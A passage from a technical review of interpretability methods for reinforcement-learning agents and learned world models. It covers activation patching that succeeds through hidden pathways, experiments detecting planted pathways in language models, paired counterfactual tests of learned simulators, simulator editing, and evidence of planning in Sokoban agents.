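It is harmful, or "pernicious" in the paper's terms, when it activates a hidden pathway. In one of the paper's examples, adding the average difference between two classes to examples of class B should turn them into class A. Class B has two kinds of example, and the edit succeeds on both. It works through a unit that natural class A examples also use for one kind, but only through a unit that is inactive in every natural example for the other. The same edit, at the same strength, can therefore succeed through the network's own mechanism in one scene and through a pathway the network doesn't naturally use in another.

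An edit can also have effects that appear only when the context changes. In an extension of the example, the edited network still answers "A" when a separate context activation is low, but switches to "C" once that activation passes 0.75. The unedited network would not switch at that level. A tester who tried only one context would miss this difference.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If an edit works through a hidden pathway, researchers can still claim that the edit can steer the agent, but they have less reason to claim that the agent normally controls its behavior through that pathway.

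As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS loss:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × [½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)].

Here ĥ stands for the patched activations, and h* is the average of natural activations in which the variables have the values the patch should produce. If a tester patches "coin right" into a scene with the flag on the left, h* comes from real scenes with the coin on the right and the flag on the left, so the method needs distinguishing cases. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small ε brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty, used alone, cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found worked better on new classes. But the penalty reduces all divergence, and the researchers say they have no principled way to tell harmless divergence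 from harmful divergence.

### Flagging patches by distance

An obvious approach is to distrust patches that produce activations far from natural ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that does this for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library measures the *Mahalanobis distance* between patched and natural activations, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where natural activations vary little. It labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation, and the paper's experiments concern other parts of the library.

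The rule has a weakness when the tester cares only about successful patches. These all have large effects, so the label depends on distance alone. A small change can activate a hidden pathway just beyond the natural range, and the library could easily miss that pathway.

### Pathways planted on purpose

Testing whether distance works requires knowing which successes are false, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. In one task the model chose a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other it chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

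Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the input to a layer after the patched site, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u · x for any sentence in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all of those sentences, and the model's answers don't change. It becomes active only when a patch pushes x further in that direction than any sentence does. Liu and Chen could also switch the units off. If a patch gave the predicted answer but the answer flipped with the units off, the success was false.

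They scored each detection method by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose the warning score is distance, with false successes at distances 1, 2 and 4 and genuine ones at 3 and 5. The false success is further away in only one of the six pairs (4 against 3), so the AUROC is 1/6, or about 0.17.

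On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural activations and a related local measure had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change to the activations alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. Reversing the score would not be a safe fix, because the same measures were near chance on the verb task in the two Pythia models. Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82 across all the tests. These results are a good reason not to rely solely on the flag in Nadaf's library, although they don't test the library directly.

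### Holding later layers to their natural range

Liu and Chen's own method looks at what happens after the patched site. It has three steps:

1. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, record its range over natural runs that end in the same answer as the patched run, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the patched run while holding every one of these neurons within its range.
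3. Divide the margin lost in favour of the patched answer by the size of a typical natural margin, counting any gain as zero.

Suppose that in the arena example, h₂ affects the action through a later neuron that is always zero in natural runs. After the diagonal patch, holding that neuron at zero moves the margin from +1 back to −1. The loss is 2 and a typical margin is 1, so the score is 2.

The table compares methods on four kinds of planted pathway. Each range covers both tasks and all four models. The last column shows results for a variant that first moves each later layer's activations to the nearest natural-looking combination.

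| Planted pathway | Nearest-neighbour distance | Holding neurons in range | With natural combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, normally silent units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Extra input to one existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Extra input to 64 neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| Extra input to 128 neurons, each kept in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

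The high scores in the first three rows are less impressive than they look, because those pathways push individual neurons out of range, which is what the method detects. Holding the silent units at zero is almost the same as the operation that defines a false success. Liu and Chen treat these rows as a sanity check.

In the last row, every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unnatural. Holding neurons in range gave AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. The variant raised these to 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but stayed near chance on the gender task in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57). Small differences between these figures mean little, since rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed some AUROCs by up to 0.21.

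### Searches find the pathways

Searching for a direction makes false successes more likely, because the search selects whatever changes the answer most easily. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the gender task with any of the first three kinds of pathway present, the pathways supplied more than half the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On the verb task, the share of such successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

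They then barred the search from the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model and from the 32 directions in which activations varied most. The search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples, and most of those successes depended on planted pathways, which IIA alone would not have revealed.

Penalizing unnatural activations in later layers helped the unrestricted search in GPT-2. On the gender task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. It helped the barred search much less, and at least 92% of that search's remaining successes still relied on the pathways.

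Planted pathways don't show how often the problem occurs in unmodified models. In those models, holding neurons in range removed more than a typical margin in at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. The barred search also sometimes succeeded in these models. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one high-variance direction and the DAS direction excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes depended on out-of-range neurons. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends into the remaining directions, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that such successes need not be illusions.

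In Qwen, by contrast, when the search excluded one or four high-variance directions, about 30% of its successes on verbs and 12% to 14% on gender depended on neurons outside their natural range. These cases all came from patches at the last word of the sentence. Liu and Chen call them candidates, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism and later layers may compensate when the method restricts earlier ones.

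The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that drive single neurons out of range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the false successes that drove a neuron out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron in range. The method also checks only MLP neurons at the last word, so it could miss a pathway through attention.

### Checks for an agent

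All of these experiments used language models, so we can only infer that their lessons apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning. But the arithmetic of the diagonal patch holds for any network with a disconnected direction and a dormant one. It is unknown how often such patches mislead people who test game-playing or robot agents.

A tester can start by patching the whole site with activations recorded from a real scene. The source scene should match the base scene in everything except the coin. If patching a single direction has an effect but patching the whole site does not, the direction is suspect. However, the same result may also occur because two parts of the site carry genuine signals that cancel.

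Varying the strength of the patch is also informative. The tester replaces h_base with

h_base + t(h_source − h_base)

for several values of t between 0 and 1. An effect that appears only beyond t = 1 is poor evidence about ordinary behaviour. Liu and Chen found that even directions learned in the unmodified model often worked through planted pathways when the patches ranged up to four times normal strength. Values chosen by hand, like the one that steered the maze agent, need this check most. But a steady response doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. In the arena example, the diagonal patch gives a margin of −1 + 2t, exactly the same as a patch to h₃.

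The tester can then keep later layers within their natural ranges, recorded separately for episodes in which the agent goes left and those in which it goes right. The recordings should include scenes with the coin and flag apart, or the check may flag legitimate responses to them as unnatural. If the margin falls sharply, that is a reason to reject the patch as evidence about the agent's mechanism. A small loss is weaker evidence in the patch's favour, because the check can miss pathways that stay within the ranges. Planting a pathway in a copy of the agent would show whether the check can detect it there.

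With an agent in a simulator, the tester can also move the real coin, keep everything else the same, and record the later activations for comparison, which is harder to do with text. In the arena example, the real move and the diagonal patch both send the agent right, but h₂ is 0 after the move and 1 after the patch. Some differences are normal, because a patch to one site leaves other copies of the coin's side unchanged. A neuron is suspicious if its value in the patched run lies well outside the interval between its values in the base scene and after the real move. This check might catch some pathways that stay within the overall natural range, but Liu and Chen did not test it.

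If the coin and flag were always together in training, moving the real coin may also activate neurons that were inactive during it. The agent would respond the same way if it met such a scene after deployment, so this effect is not an artefact of the test.

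## Testing whether the model predicts the effects of actions and changes

A patch that passes all these checks shows that the agent acts on the coin's position, but not that the agent represents what moving the coin would do. The effects of moving the coin involve relations between variables, so in this section "world model" means a predictor, the part of an agent that forecasts what will happen next. Many planning agents have a separate predictor called a *learned simulator*, which takes the present state and a proposed action and returns a predicted next state. The theorems about general agents show how to recover a predictive model from the agent's choices. A learned simulator is easier to examine, because a tester can run it and compare its forecasts with events.

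Learned simulators train on recordings. They can forecast well by learning what usually comes next and still be wrong about the effects of a change.

### One saved state, two futures

The paired test has four steps:

1. Save the complete state of the environment, including the random seed.
2. Run the environment from that state twice, once as it is and once with a single change, such as a different action or a moved object. The difference between the outcomes is the real effect, Δ.
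3. Run the learned simulator from the same two starting points without showing it what happened. The difference between its forecasts is the predicted effect, Δ̂.
4. Repeat with many saved states and calculate

score = 1 − Σ(Δ̂ − Δ)² / ΣΔ².

A perfect simulator scores 1, and one that always predicts "no effect" scores 0. A negative score means the predictions are worse than always predicting no effect.

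Ordinary forecast accuracy can hide a failure on this test. Suppose a car will roll 10 metres, and a touch on the brake shortens that by 0.1 metres. A simulator that ignores the brake gets the distance wrong by only about 1% but misses the brake's entire effect.

Suppose the agent's simulator forecasts the reward for walking left or right in the arena. One version uses the coin's position, and another uses the flag's. The flag version forecasts 0.95 for walking to the flag's side and 0.05 for walking to the other. The table starts from a scene where the coin and flag are both on the left and the agent walks left.

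| Change | Real effect on reward | Predicted from the coin | Predicted from the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks right instead | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Flag moves to the right | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Coin moves to the right | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both objects move to the right | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |

The flag-based simulator scores 0.99 when the tester changes only the action, but −0.81 when the tester moves one object at a time. Most published paired tests change the action, so a good result on them is weak evidence that a simulator has separated the cause from a correlate, unless the saved states include cases that distinguish the two.

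### The intervention gap

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) ran paired tests on two simulated robots: Cheetah, which runs, and Finger Spin, a finger that spins a hinged object. The tests varied the motor commands and measured the effect on the speed of the torso or hinge five steps later. One of the two types of world model, LeWorldModel, learns from video, without rewards, to predict its own encoding of future frames. The other, PreJEPA, makes similar predictions from the activations of a pretrained image network.

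These simulators forecast activations, so a probe has to translate the forecasts into speeds, and a bad score could come from an error in the probe. Vakalis therefore interpreted a predicted effect only if the probe could read the current speed from real observations and detect the real effect of the commands from observations of the real outcome. The figures are R² values.

| Task and simulator | Current speed | Real effects | Predicted effects |
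|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 networks) | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 networks) | Passed | About 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 networks) | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 |

All eleven networks encoded the current speed well enough to pass, but they all predicted the outcome less accurately than the probe recovered it from the real final observations. The size of this gap varied widely. PreJEPA's predicted effects were close to zero, while LeWorldModel's on Cheetah were much worse than predicting no effect. The three Finger Spin networks differed only in their random seeds, yet one did worse than predicting no effect and the other two captured part of the real effect. A paired test on one trained network is therefore weak evidence about another.

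LeWorldModel still responded to the motor commands on Cheetah. Overall, the predicted change in its activations pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the change that the probe decodes as speed was almost unrelated to the real effect, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Comparing only whole sets of activations would have missed this problem. If predicted effects are g times too large and unrelated to the real ones, the score formula gives −g², or about −2.9 to −6.8 here, which roughly accounts for the figures in the table.

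The Cheetah result is weaker evidence because the probe detected even the real effects poorly (at most 0.198). On another set of Cheetah tests, with starting states from ordinary running, LeWorldModel failed the check on real effects, and Vakalis drew no conclusion about its predictions there. The Finger Spin figures are more convincing because the probe detected the real effects well. These experiments show only that a simulator predicted the effects of actions badly, not that it relied on a correlate.

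The simulators ranked differently on ordinary forecasts than on the paired test. On Cheetah, Vakalis also compared LeWorldModel with TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned simulator trained partly to predict reward. LeWorldModel's error in unpaired forecasts of physical quantities was less than half of TD-MPC2's (0.384 against 0.840), even though it predicted the effects of actions very poorly in the paired test.

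A tester who can't save and restore the environment can train several simulators and treat disagreement between them as a sign of a bad forecast, but this is least useful in unfamiliar situations, where a warning would matter most. For PreJEPA, the rank correlation between disagreement and forecast error was 0.678 in situations that the robot's usual policy produced, but only 0.027 when the actions were random.

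### Training on the difference

The paired test can also become a training signal. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save a simulator's state, run it once with an action and once with a reference action (usually doing nothing), and add a penalty to the network's training loss:

effect loss = average of ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖²,

where Δ is the difference between the encodings of the two real futures. Their control network trains on exactly the same runs but never compares them, so any advantage comes from the comparison and not from extra data.

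They first tried this on Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. Over three training runs, the effect loss reduced the error in predicted effects, measured in each network's own activations, by an average of 28.4%. They also measured the error in physical terms by fitting a linear readout of how far the block moved. By this measure, the networks trained with the effect loss were still better on pairs like those in training, but 3% worse on new pairs in which the block moved and the actions had not been selected for their effect. When they instead trained and tested on natural sequences of expert actions, the physical error fell by 13.5%. The improvement seems to depend on training with the same kinds of intervention as those used in the test.

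Resani and Shi also use *context twins*, which are closer to moving the flag. A context twin keeps the physical state and the action the same and changes only something irrelevant, such as a pattern drawn on the image. The predicted effect of the action should stay the same. In one version of Push-T, the network received physical positions and irrelevant numbers that had a 0.95 correlation with how the agent touched the block. When they reversed the correlation, an ordinary network's prediction error rose 2.9-fold. They then penalised differences between a network's predictions for twins. In the two runs not used to set the size of the penalty, this cut the error under the reversed correlation by 44% and 55%, and raised the error on familiar data by about 4%.

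The penalty worked less well on networks that learned from images. It made their predicted effects less sensitive to context, as measured in the activations, but also less accurate. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between distance in the activations and distance in the physical world. About 99.8% of the physical error lay along two directions, but the penalty treats every direction alike, so it mostly acts on the others.

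The researchers also tested the effect loss, without the twin penalty, on CausalWorld, where a robot finger pushes a block. When they changed the block's mass and friction, the error in predicted effects was about 20% lower than the control's. When they only reversed a misleading visual cue, the error was 3.9% lower, and it was lower in only two of three versions of the benchmark. The visual cue is more like the flag than the physics changes are, so this is limited evidence that paired training stops a model from relying on correlates. In both cases the error in ordinary forecasts rose by more than half. It no longer rose when they trained a network normally and added the effect loss for a final 2,000 updates, but the improvement under changed physics then fell to about 13%.

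In an early version of the CausalWorld benchmark, the way the researchers sampled examples was correlated with the labels. A classifier could predict the labels from the sampling alone with an AUROC of 0.834, where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers rebuilt the benchmark until that figure was 0.50. Anyone who builds paired tests should make the same check.

Paired runs can also reveal the order in which an effect spreads. If moving A changes B one step later and C a step after that, A probably affects C through B. This works only if the tester observes often enough. When two stages happen between observations, "A moves B, which moves C" and "A moves both B and C" produce the same data. A network that learned from such timing in an artificial system of six objects in a ring recovered the direct links almost perfectly (an F₁ score of 0.999) when the data included every stage. The score fell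 to 0.549 when two stages fell between observations and to 0.337 when four did, while the network's prediction error barely changed.

All of this requires an environment that the tester can restore exactly. That isn't possible with a physical robot, so the tester can only estimate the real effect.

### High reward from a poor simulator

A planning agent can succeed even though its simulator forecasts badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured this with *latent rollout consistency* (LRC). They encode the first observation of an episode, run the simulator for H steps on the recorded actions without showing it anything more, and compare the result with an encoding of what was really observed:

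LRC(H) = R²(encoding of the real observations at step H, simulator's forecast for step H).

They report it as a percentage. The tasks were deliberately easy: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. The researchers tested TD-MPC2, LeWorldModel, and DreamerV3, an agent that learns its policy inside its own simulator.

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 often earned high rewards with inaccurate simulators, especially when they received images instead of exact positions and speeds. On the cart task, a TD-MPC2 agent that received exact states earned a reward of 878 with an LRC of 83.4% at 30 steps. Another agent, which received a single image plus the speeds, earned 865 with an LRC of only 5.0%.

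Conversely, LeWorldModel with an image and the speeds had an LRC of 94.4% at 30 steps but earned only 195, because swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps and this agent has no other way to estimate what happens later.

### Planning with the simulator alone

TD-MPC2 normally looks only three steps ahead. It also has a policy that suggests actions and a learned estimate of the reward still to come, so these parts could make up for a poor simulator. To find out, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed them, along with the reward predictor, and planned with the frozen simulator alone:

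1. Fit a small probe, g, that translates the simulator's activations into physical positions and speeds.
2. At each moment, propose many sequences of actions and run the simulator forward on each.
3. Score each sequence by its distance from the goal, such as an upright pole:

cost = Σ over steps Σ over quantities of (weight) × (decoded value − goal value)².

4. Take the first action of the cheapest sequence, then plan again.

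Once they planned 20 to 50 steps ahead, agents that received exact states still did about as well as before, with rewards of around 900 on the two swing-up tasks. Agents that saw images levelled off at about 550 with the pendulum and 400 with the cart. Both kinds solved the reaching task even when they planned only one step ahead, so success on that task is almost no evidence that an agent can predict far ahead.

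With a horizon of ten steps or fewer, even the agents with accurate simulators did little better than random on the swing-up tasks, because they had no information that a bad position now could lead to a good one later. A tester who removed the reward estimate and kept the three-step horizon would therefore have mistaken the effect of the short horizon for a fault in the simulator. For agents that saw images, the probe could also explain part of the drop, because it was trained on real observations and may be inaccurate on activations that a simulator produces on its own.

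The pattern also appeared in one large TD-MPC2 network trained on 30 tasks. Reward and LRC were unrelated across the tasks (a rank correlation of −0.11), and most of the walking tasks combined nearly maximal reward with an LRC close to zero. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah and found that the networks with worse forecasts of physical quantities earned less reward (a rank correlation of −0.90). The two results are compatible because the first compares tasks and the second compares networks on a single task. Five related networks are also thin evidence. In both cases, reward-related measures were a poor guide to the simulator. Vakalis's largest network was among the best at predicting reward and the worst at forecasting the physical quantities.

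A low LRC doesn't show which part is at fault. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a perfect simulator and added noise to the encoder, LRC collapsed but the reward could stay high. A high LRC doesn't show that a simulator predicts the effects of actions correctly either, since one that leaves out the brake would still predict the motion of a rolling car very well. LRC is best used to rule out simulators before a paired test.

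### Learning from a few examples

Some networks predict sequences and have no separate simulator to run on a proposed change. For these, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, look at what the network learns next. A learner that sees only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its guesses show which situations it treats as alike. Their *inductive bias probe* works as follows:

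1. Write down the suspected world model, which says when two inputs lead to the same state. In the board game Othello, two different lists of moves can lead to the same board.
2. Generate many small datasets, each of which gives every state a random label of 0 or 1.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset. The researchers used 100 datasets of 100 examples.
4. Test the copies on new inputs. Inputs with the same state should get the same label, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

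In the arena, a tester could train copies of the agent to label scenes where the coin and flag are together, then separate them and see which one determines the label. This would show which object the agent learns from more readily, but not which one it walks to.

The main experiment concerned planets. The researchers trained a network of 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

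F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the bodies. For our own solar system they gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance at all. When the researchers gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and speeds, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

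The result probably does not come from missing information alone. The path of a light planet around a heavy star barely depends on the planet's mass, so the network could not have worked out the force from the path alone. The researchers reduced this problem by including two labelled moments from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths depend on both masses, and the formula was still wrong (m₁/eʳ).

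Five kinds of network gave mixed results on simpler problems. For an agent that moves along a line of five positions, training on sequences of moves made every kind of network more likely to treat inputs with the same state alike. For Othello, a transformer trained on games was no better than an untrained one at treating inputs with the same board alike (0.703 against 0.708), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 against 0.843). The networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, which they don't need to tell apart to predict legal moves.

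### Does fine-tuning reveal the model or alter it?

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so the network that produced the nonsensical force law is not quite the one that predicted the orbits. Vafa and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by treating the original network as a learning algorithm and asking what it learns from new data. That is a sensible question about a network that people will adapt to new tasks, but it is different from asking how an agent makes its present decisions.

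A bad result could mean that the original network had no Newtonian model, or that it had one but fine-tuning did not draw on it because some other feature fitted the few examples more easily. A good result is also ambiguous, because fairly brief training can add knowledge that a network lacked. Resani and Shi's 2,000 extra updates, for example, improved a simulator's predicted effects.

Comparisons with untrained networks show how much the design and the fine-tuning contribute by themselves. The comparison with a learner given the true state shows less about this, because that learner never had to work out the state from the orbit.

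A tester could add two checks. The first is to freeze the original weights and train only a new output. If this succeeds where full fine-tuning failed, the original network already contained the information, although its own output may never have used it. In the pendulum network, for example, the energy reading had no effect on the output until researchers trained a new output on it. The second check is to repeat the original task after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned network can no longer predict orbits, it has changed too much for its force law to be evidence about the original.

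### Editing the simulator and letting it run

A tester can avoid retraining by editing the simulator's activations and observing how its predictions change. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied two simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong: IRIS, which predicts a sequence of image pieces, and DIAMOND, which generates whole frames. Linear probes read the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, and did better in Pong (0.97 and 0.98). Probes on the raw pixels gave a negative R² for the ball in Breakout, so the simulators had made its position easier to read. They had not done this for the paddle, whose position a probe could already read almost perfectly from the pixels.

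Zhang then shifted the activations in one layer of IRIS along the directions that the Breakout probes had found. The larger the shift, the more the next prediction changed, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these directions. The correlations are limited evidence for this, because a large enough shift in almost any direction will change a network's output. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, and measured only how much the prediction changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to match the shift.

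Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter test. They trained a network with 192 activations to simulate two colliding discs, using ordinary runs and runs in which one disc's velocity suddenly changed. They then looked for a small set of directions in the activations that could produce such a change. The edit was

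z* = z + Uc,

where z stands for the activations, U holds the directions and c says how far to move along each. A simple formula calculates c from the present state and the requested change in velocity, so the tester never needs the activations of the altered run. After one edit, the network had to predict the next 12 steps by itself, and the researchers compared its predictions with what the discs would really have done.

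The edits worked with four directions but not with one or two. The researchers fixed the method and then repeated the test on three new networks in two kinds of scene, requiring at least 80% of edits to succeed in each kind. Two networks passed in both. For the third, 97% of edits succeeded in one kind of scene but only 71% in the other. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks, and edits to the wrong disc or at the wrong time did not reproduce the effect. This is good evidence that the edits set a particular disc's velocity and that the network's later predictions depended on it.

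Within one step, at least about 97% of the edit's influence had passed from those four directions into the rest of the activations, so the result doesn't show that the network stores velocity in them. They are a convenient way to introduce a change, which the whole network then carries forward.

When the researchers tried to change a disc's position instead, the intended edit passed the basic accuracy test in all three networks, but so did a random edit and no edit at all. Without these comparisons, the position edit would have appeared to work.

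An edit can also succeed at first and then fade. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and a third simulator, STORM, once each and followed the next eight predictions. The tasks were the survival game Crafter, balancing a pole on a cart, and CoinRun, where the score measured how accurately the simulator predicted the terrain. As a reference, they replaced the activations at a site with ones computed from real observations. In one CoinRun episode with STORM, this replacement raised accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, still above the unedited run's 61.3%.

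This reference patch improved the later predictions in all nine combinations of simulator and task, though in five of them the average benefit shrank over longer prediction horizons. The researchers also tried ten methods that learn how to edit from training examples, without access to the reference activations for the episode being tested. The best of these beat the reference patch in only one combination, DreamerV3 balancing the pole. The methods often failed on new episodes, and in 25 of 90 cases an edit that had helped on the validation data did harm on the test data. A failed edit of this kind may therefore reflect the limits of the editing method more than those of the simulator.

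Yao and colleagues tested which parts of a simulator preserve the effect of an edit. They let the edit take effect, restored one part of the simulator to its unedited value a step later, and measured how much of the benefit remained. The effect persisted mainly through the newest generated frame in DIAMOND, through the recurrent memory in DreamerV3, and through both the current state and the stored history in STORM. A tester who edits only the current state of a simulator like STORM may therefore see the effect fade, because the stored history still reflects the old situation.

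Training an edit to improve later predictions sometimes helps. When the researchers adjusted one editing method to improve the four predictions after the edit instead of the edited prediction itself, its average benefit over eight steps rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points for DIAMOND with the pole. For DIAMOND on CoinRun, the same adjustment turned a benefit of 0.39 points into a loss of 1.17 points.

These edits repaired whole predictions but did not separate individual features of the scene. To separate the coin from the flag, the tester would patch in activations from a scene where only the coin had moved, run the simulator forward, and compare its forecast with what happens when the real coin moves. Patching in activations from a scene where only the flag had moved should leave the forecast reward unchanged.

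## Evidence from planning agents, board-game models and language-model agents

Many agents have no separate simulator a tester could edit and run, but some of them still plan several moves ahead. Researchers have studied this most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. Because a Sokoban plan is a forecast, "world model" means a predictor in that case. In the other cases below, it means whatever represents the present state, such as the discs on a board or the walls of a maze.

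### Reading and changing a Sokoban agent's plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned Sokoban from reward alone. The network has three convolutional layers, which each run three times before every move. Each layer has 32 activations per grid square.

The researchers looked for two features of each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each feature could also take the value "never". Linear probes that read only the 32 activations at one square predicted both features far better than probes that read the raw grid. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input greatly improved the raw-grid probes but barely improved the activation probes. The network had therefore already gathered the relevant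 information at each square.

The agent's plans also improved with more computation. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers made it stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes predicted its later moves more accurately over those rounds.

To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the first move to those at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with random edits of similar size, across 200 levels of each kind.

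| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, random edit | Box takes long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent clearly acts on the planned moves, although the evidence for boxes in the first layer is weaker. The effects of random edits varied widely, with a standard deviation as high as 38 percentage points, so some random directions must have worked quite often.

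### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another network of the same design and read its plan without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 carry planned moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box at that square to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

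When the researchers erased what these 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. Edits to the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits along a probe's directions. For the channels that carry the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely accompany the planned moves, which is the coin-and-flag problem inside the network.

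The weights show how the plan forms:

1. Weights that read the image create short pieces of path next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called *kernels*, extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so another route can take over.
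4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until one wins.

The researchers tested the third step by forcing the negative activations to be positive. This stopped the erasing in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves and 48.9% of cases in the channels for the next few moves. Strengthening the kernels also let the network solve a level of 40 × 40 squares, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels. Four more training runs produced similar channels and kernels.

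The kernels encode where a push in each direction moves a box, so they are part of a model of what actions do. But researchers have not tested the network's forecasts with the kind of paired test they have applied to learned simulators.

### Why a plan is not evidence about the target

Evidence of planning can show how an agent reaches a place without showing why it goes there. An arena agent could plan a perfect ten-step route to the flag, and probes would decode the route and edits would divert it, as in Sokoban. The CoinRun agents were also good at getting past obstacles while heading to the wrong place.

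In Sokoban, the designers set what causes reward: the agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. But Bush and colleagues' edits changed only the route, and did not test whether the agent responds to targets or to some other feature that had accompanied them in training.

Taufeeque and colleagues' analysis of the weights is more informative on this point. It shows that the image of the target itself starts the backward half of the plan, which is good evidence that the agent responds to the target's appearance and not just to the layout of the walls. In training, though, the target's appearance always marked the place that earned the reward. If every target had also had a lamp beside it, the same kernels might have started the plan from the lamp. A direct test would be to train an agent on levels with a lamp beside every target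 and then move the lamps.

The researchers did separate a cause from a correlate for one feature, route length. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a shorter route yields more reward, but the network seems to have no measure of a route's length. It takes the first route to connect a box with a target, which is usually the shortest because paths grow one square at a time.

To test whether the network responds to a route's length or to how soon the route connects, researchers built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares. They set the starting activations so that each route had only two squares left to fill. The network chose the longer route because its last stretch produced stronger activations. When the long route had three squares left to fill and the short one had two, the network chose the short one. The network therefore acts on how soon a route connects, which is a correlate of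 length.

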